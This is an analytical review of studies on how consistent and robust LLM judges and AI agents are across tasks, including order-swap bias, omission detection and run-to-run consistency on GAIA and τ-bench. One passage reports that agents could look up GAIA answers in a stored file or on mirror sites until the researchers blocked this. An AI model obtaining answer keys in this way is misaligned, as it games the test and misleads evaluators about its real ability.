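
Vague criteria may be another cause. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a violent request, which is easy to see in the text, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. Essay quality is more like cultural sensitivity, since reasonable graders can differ about what it means.

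The judges' order also changes between tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues publish how often each judge gave the same answer under both wordings, regardless of whether it was right. When all 25 judges are ranked by this agreement rate, the Spearman correlation is 0.42 between factuality and coherence, 0.28 between factuality and relevance, and 0.06 between coherence and relevance. Magistral Small ranks second to last on factuality but seventh on coherence, because its agreement was about the same on both (80.4% and 82.0%) while most other judges' agreement was much lower on coherence. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, is in the top four on all three tasks.

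Formatting failures weaken the two correlations that involve relevance. The researchers counted unreadable replies as disagreements, and some judges gave many such replies on relevance. A Claude Sonnet model came last on relevance with 58.4% agreement, but 22% of its replies were unreadable. It ranked sixth on coherence, so its low place in RAND's essay test does not mean Claude models are generally unsteady when they rate on a scale.

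### A strong judge that misses omissions

A judge's overall accuracy can also hide trouble with one kind of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers seven judges and six benchmarks, all of which ask the judge to choose between two answers. The judges were a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash), plus Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

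The researchers built one of the benchmarks, JudgeReva, to control how the two answers differ. They took 2,092 questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics and had GPT-4o write a flawed counterpart to each correct answer. Each flawed answer has one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim, or a missing but necessary qualification, such as a legal exception or a reason not to prescribe a drug.

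Li and colleagues report eight conditions. Four are the types of error. Three are perturbations: polishing the style of both answers, padding the flawed answer to about twice its length, and swapping the order of the answers. The last is whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict.

Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, so the researchers examined the 245 questions that at least one judge got wrong. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, and led on five of the eight conditions (invented facts, reversed logic and all three perturbations). But it chose the right answer on only 59.2% of the omission items, 11.3 points behind Claude Haiku 4.5. It ranked sixth of the seven judges on those items, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56.4%.

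That subset had only 39 omission items, and the margins of error for Sonnet and Haiku overlap widely. The full benchmark, with 523 omission items, is better evidence of Sonnet's weakness. Sonnet came last there with 86%, while the other six judges scored between 92% and 95%.

Li and colleagues also made 139 harder pairs without selecting for the judges' mistakes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a small flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to each flawed one. On the 30 omission items in this set, Sonnet scored 36.7% and Haiku 33.3%, so Haiku's lead disappeared. Llama 3.3 70B did best with 56.7%, followed by GPT-4o mini with 51.7%, although both were among the three weakest judges overall.

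The researchers conclude that a judge's overall accuracy does not predict how well it detects omissions. That seems right, but it doesn't mean GPT-4o mini detects them well, because guessing would score 50%. The five judges that scored below 50% chose the answer that left out a qualification more often than not, perhaps because true statements had been added to it.

The finding shows that an otherwise strong judge can be weak at detecting omissions, which matters to anyone who uses one to review contracts or medical advice. It does not show that a robustness ranking fails to transfer between tasks, because omissions are one type of error within a single benchmark and the score measures how often verdicts are correct rather than how consistent they are.

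### Resistance to order swaps

The same study contains the strongest evidence that a robustness ranking can transfer. Li and colleagues ran every item in both orders on all six benchmarks, and measured

position robustness = items judged correctly in both orders / all items

They then ranked the seven judges on each benchmark and compared the rankings. Across the 15 pairs of benchmarks, the rank correlation averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The benchmarks are quite varied. MT-Bench uses human preferences between chatbot replies, LLMBar tests whether a reply follows instructions, and JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong. The perfect correlation is between JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a version with misleading cues added. The cues cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 66.4% to 15.6%, but the order of the judges stayed the same.

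The researchers report that rankings by type of error transferred only in part. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on JudgeReva, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led on JudgeBench. But the contrast with order swaps is less clear than it sounds. The other benchmarks do not label their errors, so the researchers used categories such as knowledge questions as a substitute. The published scores give a correlation of 0.74 between invented facts on JudgeReva and knowledge questions on JudgeBench, slightly above the 0.71 for order swaps on the same two benchmarks. Overclaims and omissions have no substitute on any other benchmark, so nobody knows whether those rankings transfer.

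Position robustness also depends on accuracy, because an item counts only if the judge is correct in both orders. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of JudgeReva items, but that verdict was right on only 61.0% of items and wrong on the other 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 96.9% of items and was right both times on 95.3%. Within JudgeReva, the ranking by position robustness correlates at 0.93 with the ranking by detection of invented facts. The rankings may therefore agree across benchmarks largely because the same judges are accurate on all of them.

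An appendix to the study reports pure consistency, which ignores whether the verdicts are right, but only for JudgeReva. Ignoring correctness there hardly changes the ranking for order swaps, apart from a tie between Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the ranking changes with the perturbation. Sonnet was the most consistent judge under order swaps and padding but sixth under polished style. Llama 3.3 70B was second under polished style and sixth under the other two. The correlation between order swaps and polished style is only 0.04, although six of the seven judges are within three points of one another on style.

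The best data on pure consistency across more than one benchmark come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In March and April 2026, they measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict after a swap on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench. Ranking the judges by those published rates gives a correlation of 0.66 between the two benchmarks. That is lower than the average of 0.87 for the stricter measure and the 0.93 that Li and colleagues found for the same two benchmarks, though the judges differ.

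The three steadiest judges were the same on both benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 3.5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.0% on JudgeBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second and third. Lower down, Llama 3.3 70B fell from sixth to fifteenth as its rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while GPT-5.4 climbed from eleventh to fourth. (The researchers switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, which may have affected the newer models most.)

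Even this measure is closely tied to accuracy. Norman and colleagues also report each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels. The ranking by that agreement correlates with the ranking by resistance to swaps at 0.89 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on MT-Bench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found the same link on LLMBar, where accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts had a correlation of -0.957 across eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges. Order should have little effect on a judge that can clearly tell which answer is better. But accuracy does not remove the problem, since MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

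As with shuffled exam options, repeatability poorly predicts resistance to swaps. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both benchmarks. But after a swap, it changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, the highest rate of any judge, and 36.7% on JudgeBench.

A developer choosing a judge to compare pairs of answers can therefore use an order-swap ranking from another benchmark as a reasonable first guide, especially for the judges at the top. The ranking offers little help in choosing a judge to score essays one at a time, because that task doesn't involve presenting answers in any order.

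## Do agents that are consistent at one kind of work stay consistent at another?

The best evidence so far suggests that an agent's consistency at one kind of work only weakly predicts its consistency at another. Researchers at Princeton tested 15 models as agents on web research and on airline customer service. The agents' accuracy rankings were nearly the same on both tasks (a rank correlation of 0.95), but their rankings by how consistently they succeeded or failed were much less similar (about 0.4). When the researchers reworded the instructions, the agents whose performance held up best on one task were no more likely than the rest to hold up on the other.

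### Why a second run can go differently

An agent works in a loop. It picks a tool, such as a web search, reads what comes back, and picks again based on everything it has read so far. If it words its first search slightly differently, it gets different pages, and every later choice depends on different material.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions. By the second step, Llama 3.1 70B had taken different actions across its runs on 50.5% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had done so on only 4% to 6%.

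Switching off random word choice reduces this variation but does not always end it. In a smaller test by Mehta with that setting, Llama took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions over five runs, while Claude took only one. Rabanser and colleagues, who ran the Princeton study, point to rounding errors in the hardware, which depend on the order of the arithmetic. That order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling.

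Two runs of the same task can differ in outcome, steps and cost, and an agent that is consistent in one of these may not be consistent in the others. An agent may book the right flight every time but check the customer's details at a different point in each run, which makes it harder to audit. It may also succeed every time but use ten times as many tool calls on one run as on another, which makes it hard to budget for.

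### Scoring the outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, as noted earlier, by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. With five runs per task, the possible values are:

| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.0 or 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeds in five, four and three out of five runs on three tasks scores (1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.47. A single failure in five runs lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, even if it gives five different wrong answers, because the formula uses only success and failure.

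An error in an early preprint of the study made the measure even harsher. Its variance formula gave a value above the intended maximum whenever any runs disagreed, so four successes out of five produced a negative number, which the researchers' software rounded up to zero. The early figures were therefore just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. All the Princeton figures below use the corrected formula.

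### Fifteen agents at two kinds of work

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (spring 2026). The Princeton team ran them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which most people could answer with some patience by browsing the web, reading files or running code. The agent's answer must match the reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

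Besides repeating each task, the team applied three perturbations:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- The test software renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and numbers.
- The test software made tool calls fail 20% of the time, mostly with timeouts and server errors.

Most agents lost little accuracy to failed calls or changed formats. But the test of failed calls was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about one failure in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 2% of all calls, reaches the agent. Even so, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA in this test, though it kept all of its accuracy on τ-bench. The rewritten instructions separated the agents more clearly, with agents keeping between 66%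 and 100% of their original accuracy on GAIA.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, has each agent's average over the two benchmarks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has the GAIA figures alone. The τ-bench figures follow by subtraction, once the rows of the two tables are paired by their figures. Spearman's formula then gives these correlations between the agents' order on GAIA and their order on τ-bench:

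| Agents ranked by | Correlation between GAIA and τ-bench |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability score | about 0.7 |
| Outcome consistency | about 0.4 |
| Combined consistency (outcome, steps and resources) | about 0.1 |
| Consistency in the order of steps | about 0 |
| Share of accuracy kept under rewritten instructions | about 0 |

These figures are rough because Princeton rounds its scores to two decimals and there are only 15 agents. For outcome consistency, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

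Three agents show how the order changes. The ranks in brackets run from 1 for the most consistent to 15.

| Agent | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 (13) | 79.5% | 0.83 (3=) |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 (14=) | 60.3% | 0.79 (5=) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 (1=) | 20.5% | 0.76 (7) |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are among the more consistent agents at customer service (τ-bench) and among the least consistent at web research (GAIA). They account for much of the disagreement between the two rankings, and the correlation rises from about 0.4 to about 0.7 without them. Claude 3 Haiku ties for most consistent on GAIA mainly because it fails so regularly. Four much stronger agents, which score 68% to 79% on GAIA, are among the five most consistent there and the six most consistent on τ-bench. A buyer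 who picked from the top of either ranking and ignored agents that are consistently wrong would have done reasonably well on the other task.

The τ-bench ranks depend on very few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but most of the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three. On the page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for example, the accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, and the outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to three runs that agree on 21 tasks and disagree on 5. By the same arithmetic, the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* imply disagreement on 6 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku's runs therefore disagreed on only two more of the 26 tasks than GPT-5.5's did.

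The score also depends on the number of runs. A task that an agent solves half the time scores 0.33 on average with three runs and 0.20 with five, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. The GAIA scores are more stable because a single task can change them by at most 0.006. A few unusual tasks therefore can't explain the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's 0.84 and GPT-5.5's 0.60 on GAIA.

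The results for rewritten instructions have a similar weakness. Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy on GAIA, the smallest share of any agent, but all of it on τ-bench. However, it solves only about 5 of the 26 τ-bench tasks to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest why agents behave differently on the two benchmarks. An airline booking system allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so an agent that slightly misreads an instruction often still reaches the right result. On the open web, the same misreading can start a completely different search. Resource use fits this explanation, since it varied more between runs on GAIA than on τ-bench for every agent. GPT-5.2's resource scores of 0.54 and 0.81 imply that its cost, time and number of calls typically varied by about 62% of their average on GAIA and 21% on τ-bench.

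Earlier versions of the study may also have overstated how consistent some agents are on GAIA. The team found that agents could look up the correct answers in a stored file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, which would make them very consistent. It blocked both routes before producing the current figures.

Princeton's *Key Findings* page states that reliability profiles depend heavily on the type of task, and that an agent may be reliable at open-ended research but struggle at structured customer service, or the reverse. The figures support this for consistency and for how agents handle rewritten instructions, but less well for the overall reliability score, where the order of the agents is fairly similar on both benchmarks. That score includes how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and the match tends to be closer in more accurate agents. A company that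 sets a minimum consistency score before deployment, as Princeton recommends, would need to measure consistency on the work the agent will do.

### Easy and hard questions on GAIA

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from those that need one or two steps to those that need six or more. All the models were less accurate on harder questions. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency mostly rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. It did not usually dip at the middle level, as one might expect if agents nearly always passed easy questions and nearly always failed hard ones. The researchers think the agents that became more consistent on harder questions probably just failed more regularly. Because the trends differ between models, a ranking made on easy questions may not hold on hard ones, as with Jev on the exams.

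Costs became less predictable on harder questions for most models. Gemini models and many Claude models also took far more actions on them. Resistance to failed calls and changed formats stayed about the same at every difficulty level, and the researchers conclude that this kind of robustness depends little on difficulty. But most agents scored close to the maximum on both tests, so a trend would be hard to detect. Accuracy under rewritten instructions varied more across the levels.

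### Does ambiguity matter more than the model?

GAIA and τ-bench differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changes the ranking. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, varied the kind of request while keeping the tools the same. The study used 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, and ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, so any variation comes from the model. Six models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) did each task ten times with random word choice switched on.

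Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The agents were less consistent from run to run on these. The similarity of their tool sequences averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the clearer tasks. The overlap in the inputs they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72.

Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity affects consistency more than the choice of model does, and advises developers to write clearer instructions before they switch models. The supporting comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses two different statistics. For consistency in what the agents typed into the tools, Yagubyan compares a gap of 0.74 standard deviations between vague and clear tasks with the 8% of variation associated with the choice of model. Converted to the same scale, that gap also accounts for about 8% of the variation.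 For consistency in the choice and order of tools, the model accounts for more of the variation (15%) than ambiguity does (about 5%).

Much of the difference between models comes from Llama 3.3 70B. Its tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.71, which fell to 0.63 on tasks that combine several tools and 0.54 on vague tasks. The other models stayed above 0.80 even on vague tasks. A test on clear requests would have understated the gap in consistency between Llama and the other models on vague ones.

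Some of this variation does no harm. When an agent's tool sequences were very similar from run to run, it completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Variation in the inputs it gave the tools had no clear link to success. The scoring counts "Alice" and "alice" as different inputs, although the simulated address book treats them as the same. All of these figures come from only 19 tasks, and four vague ones, so they could change with a different set of requests.

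### Consistent steps and wrong answers

The best evidence that agents' consistency carries over comes from Mehta, who compared four models on two very different kinds of work. In HotpotQA, the agent has three simple tools and answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes bugs in real software and can run any command. Mehta measured how much the number of steps an agent took varied between runs of the same task, relative to the average. The models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 varying least, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On SWE-bench, the variation ranged from 17.7% for Claude to 68.9% for Llama.

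Mehta calls consistency a stable property of a model that does not depend on the benchmark. Four models are too few to establish that, since two random orders of four would match by chance one time in 24. Princeton's figures for 15 agents are also evidence against it, because they show almost no agreement between benchmarks on which agents keep their steps in the same order. The two measures differ, but both describe how an agent works rather than whether it succeeds. Probably only large gaps, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, persist from one kind of work to another.

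On most questions, models that take consistent steps are more often correct. On HotpotQA, models answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Hard questions were an exception. Mehta counted 61 cases in which a model worked consistently on a hard question, and its usual answer was scored as wrong in 52 of them (85%).

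That figure overstates the problem. One person checked the 52 answers and found that about 30% were right but worded differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the 61 cases. The error rate was also bound to be high, because a question counted as hard only if the four models averaged under 40% correct on it. With more forgiving scoring, consistent runs were right 9 to 16 points more often than inconsistent ones, even on hard questions.

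A consistent agent can repeat the same mistake every time, and some models do this more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked consistently in 61% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Rerunning a task and looking for disagreement will therefore catch a larger share of Llama's errors than of Claude's, even though Claude is more consistent and more accurate.

### Newer models on long coding tasks

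The models in these studies are now several generations old. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 100 programming tasks in October 2026. Experienced engineers wrote each task for a real software project, and a typical solution changes 471 lines of code. The graders give partial credit, from 0 to 100%. Each model tried each task five times, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task.

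Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did well on different tasks within this one kind of work. The Pearson correlation between their task scores was only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they were at least 40 points apart. Because each score is an average over five runs, this correlation measures success rather than consistency.

Full credit on all five runs was rare. It happened in only 26 of the 699 pairings of model and task. This measure mixes ability with consistency, and the researchers picked the tasks to be hard for current models, which keeps the number low. A fairer test of consistency starts from the tasks that a model solved fully at least once:

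| Model | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit on all five runs | Average spread between runs of one task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 1 | 11.0 |

GPT-6 Astra repeated its success on 15 of 36 tasks (42%), and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 of 47 (19%). Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Opus suits a user who can run several attempts and check them, while GPT-6 Astra suits one who needs the first attempt to work. GPT-6 Astra also took a median of 33 steps per run, compared with 160 for Opus. The researchers discarded and repeated any run that hit a limit on steps or length, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini, so those two models may be less consistent in practice than measured.

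Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied the most between runs of the same task, but its total score varied the least of all seven models, with a margin of only 0.4 points for variation between runs. Its good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks. A company that reran the whole benchmark and compared only the totals would miss the variation within tasks and conclude that Fable was the most consistent model.

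## Is robustness a trait of the model, or does it come from mastering the task?

Robustness comes more from mastering the task than from any general trait of the model. Models are usually more robust on tasks they are good at, partly because a model that is almost always right can rarely change its answer. But two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in robustness, and one training method has made models more robust with little change in their accuracy.

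### What the two explanations predict

If robustness is a general trait of a model, robustness rankings should look similar on every task, and testing models on one task would be enough to show how they rank on the others.

If robustness comes from mastering the task, the robustness ranking on each task should follow the accuracy ranking on that task. A model that beats its rivals at law but trails them at chemistry would be the most robust on law questions and the least robust on chemistry questions.

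These explanations are hard to tell apart because a model that is good at one task is usually good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor, general capability, accounted for 75% of the variation. Even if robustness came only from mastery, the most capable models would be the steadiest on most tasks, and robustness rankings would transfer fairly well. A high correlation between two robustness rankings is therefore weak evidence for a trait. Comparing equally accurate models, or changing a model's robustness while its accuracy stays the same, would give stronger evidence.

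The agent results fit neither explanation well. The Princeton agents' accuracy rankings were nearly the same on web research and customer service, but their consistency rankings agreed only weakly. If consistency followed accuracy, the consistency rankings should have matched almost as closely as the accuracy rankings. A strong general trait should also have produced closer agreement.

### Nine models on easy and hard datasets

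Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the strongest case that robustness comes from mastering the task. In February 2026 they reported tests of nine open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, on six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, in which the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA. They took 100 questions from each dataset and asked each one in 24 ways, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of text noise (none, tabs in place of spaces, or random characters around the prompt) and two levels of randomness in the model's word choice. They measured robustness mainly by the identical-answer share.

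Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across the 54 pairings of model and dataset. On IMDB, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. The researchers conclude that robustness depends mainly on competence at the task. They suggest robustness needs less separate attention, since it is likely to improve as accuracy does.

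The 92.4% shows that models are steadier on easy datasets than on hard ones, but it says little about which model is steadiest on any one dataset. Average accuracy ran from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. By calculation from the published scores, about 87% of the variation in accuracy lies between datasets, and only 13% between models on the same dataset. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

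| | Easy dataset: accuracy | Easy dataset: robustness | Hard dataset: accuracy | Hard dataset: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 95% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Model F | 96% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Model G | 97% | 86% | 42% | 16% |

Over these six pairings, accuracy explains 99% of the variance in robustness. Yet on each dataset the most accurate model is the least robust.

The study found an exception on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, at about 94%, but the larger model gave identical answers on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, that 22-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, and task mastery, as measured by accuracy, cannot explain it.

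Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite ToRR, an earlier benchmark of reasoning about tables, and reprint its scores for 14 models from 2024 on two of its datasets. WikiTableQuestions asks about tables from Wikipedia, and FinQA asks for calculations from financial reports. ToRR takes the gap between a model's best and worst score on each question, averages the gaps, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a robustness score. Spearman's formula gives these correlations:

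| Rankings compared | All 14 models | Without Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness on WikiTableQuestions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy and robustness on FinQA | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on the two datasets | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Robustness on the two datasets | 0.14 | 0.23 |

On WikiTableQuestions, the more accurate models are also more robust, as the mastery explanation predicts. On FinQA, the least accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, is the most robust, because its accuracy is only 4% and its score has little room to vary. Among the other models, robustness follows accuracy fairly well on FinQA too.

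Even so, the robustness rankings on the two datasets barely agree, with a correlation of 0.23. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, ranks ninth on WikiTableQuestions and second on FinQA. Mastery could cause robustness and still leave transfer weak, because the three correlations that link the two rankings through accuracy are all imperfect. If accuracy were the only link, the correlation between the robustness rankings would be roughly the product of those three, 0.91 × 0.72 × 0.74, or 0.48. The measured correlation is lower, but with 13 models the difference could be chance.

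### How accuracy produces consistency by arithmetic

Suppose a model has a 96% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of being right on all of k variants of a question is then 0.96 multiplied by itself k times:

| Accuracy on one variant | Right on all 6 | Right on all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 78% | 38% |
| 90% | 53% | 8% |

A strict measure of robustness can make two models look very different when one is only slightly more accurate. On such a measure, a 6-point gap in accuracy becomes a 25-point gap over 6 variants and a 30-point gap over 24.

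Real errors are rarely independent. If all of a model's errors fall on the same 4% of questions, it answers the other 96% correctly under any number of variants. If its errors across 24 variants are spread over as many questions as possible, it answers only 4% of questions correctly under all of them. A model with an average accuracy of 96% can therefore have an all-correct share anywhere from 4% to 96%, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same questions.

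On IMDB, errors clustered strongly in particular reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated that if errors were independent, the answers would have been identical on only 33% to 54% of the reviews, but they measured 81% to 94%.

### Failures that gather on particular theorems

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) measured what is left once this arithmetic is removed. It gave nine models (including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 50 theorems, each in about seven wordings, and asked whether each statement was true. GPT-4o gave different answers to two wordings of one theorem, agreeing that every natural number divides zero but denying that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

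Accuracy on individual statements ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini. The share of theorems that a model got right in every wording ranged from 50% to 82%. To find out how much of that 32-point range came from accuracy alone, the researchers randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong marks among all the statements 10,000 times, which kept its accuracy the same but scattered its failures. The range widened to 40.3 points in the shuffled data, so differences in accuracy are enough to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

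The shuffling also showed that a model that fails one wording of a theorem is more likely than usual to fail another wording of the same theorem. The real all-correct shares were about 9 points higher on average than the shuffled ones, and for six of the eight models in this test the difference was too large to be chance. This pattern fits a narrower version of the mastery explanation, in which robustness depends on how well the model has mastered the particular question.

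Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar in four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from particular pairings of phrasing and example, and on two of the tasks the share was more than 70%. Few phrasings were the best or the worst for every example.

Thomas and Thomas then counted how often at least one rewording led a model to a wrong answer on a theorem it had got right in the original wording. On the 43 theorems that every model got right at first, this happened 4.7% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They argue that this comparison removes the arithmetic effect of accuracy, since all the models had answered the same theorems correctly.

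It removes only part of the effect. Each theorem still has about six rewordings, and one failure counts as a slip. The models' accuracy on these 43 theorems over all wordings ranged from 87% to 97%. If errors were independent, those rates would produce slips on about 57% and 17% of the theorems, a gap of 40 points. The measured gap was 37. The result shows that Haiku is worse at recognising theorems it knows when the wording changes, but it doesn't show a difference in steadiness beyond that difference in accuracy.

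The failures are repeatable. When the researchers ran each statement eight times with random word choice switched on, Haiku consistently failed at least one rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 10.6% for Sonnet and 4.0% for DeepSeek V3. But Haiku is the only clear outlier, and the differences among most of the other models are too small to rank them with 50 theorems.

Robustness also depended on which answer was correct. Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false version of each theorem and reworded the false versions too. Haiku erred on rewordings of 39.6% of the true theorems it had first accepted, but only 14.6% of the false ones it had first rejected. Sonnet's figures were 12.8% and 6.7%. So a model can look much more robust on a test whose correct answers are mostly "false", even if the mathematics is the same.

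On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ran from 38% to 81%, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, varied least between wordings. DeepSeek R1 moved from sixth to first in steadiness, and o4-mini from third to second. The correlation between accuracy and variation also weakened, from -0.97 to -0.42. This is also partly arithmetic. Right and wrong answers are most mixed at 50% accuracy, so higher accuracy means less variation above that level and more variation below it. The multiple-choice results of Lunardi and colleagues fit this pattern too. The prediction that robustness follows accuracy therefore holds only for models that are reasonably good at the task.

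### Current models on simple questions

Kelly and colleagues' questions are a good test of whether mastery brings robustness, because they are simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and the best current models almost always get them right. In November 2026, the top five of the 18 models (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon) were correct on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right on all 16 tries at a family of four variants, with four tries per variant, they averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

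Whether this result counts for or against mastery depends on the standard. The models did much better than the average of about 60% that the same accuracies would give if all 16 tries were independent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found something similar on IMDB, where models with similar accuracy gave identical answers on 81% to 94% of the reviews. In both studies, near-perfect accuracy does bring high robustness. But a failure in one family out of seven is too many for a company that needs the right answer every time. For such work, it is hard to accept the advice to pay less attention to robustness once accuracy is high.

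A model's failures on one question are only weakly related to its failures on that question's variants. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is only slightly above the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants were unrelated. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill altogether would have failed the other three as well.

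Different models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions drew 11 wrong answers in total. The researchers checked that the question was clear and its answer correct. Such a variant is harder for today's models than the others, so failing it reflects the question's difficulty more than a particular model's lack of robustness.

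The 86% reflects steady error as well as inconsistency. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The figure also probably understates how reliable current models are on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

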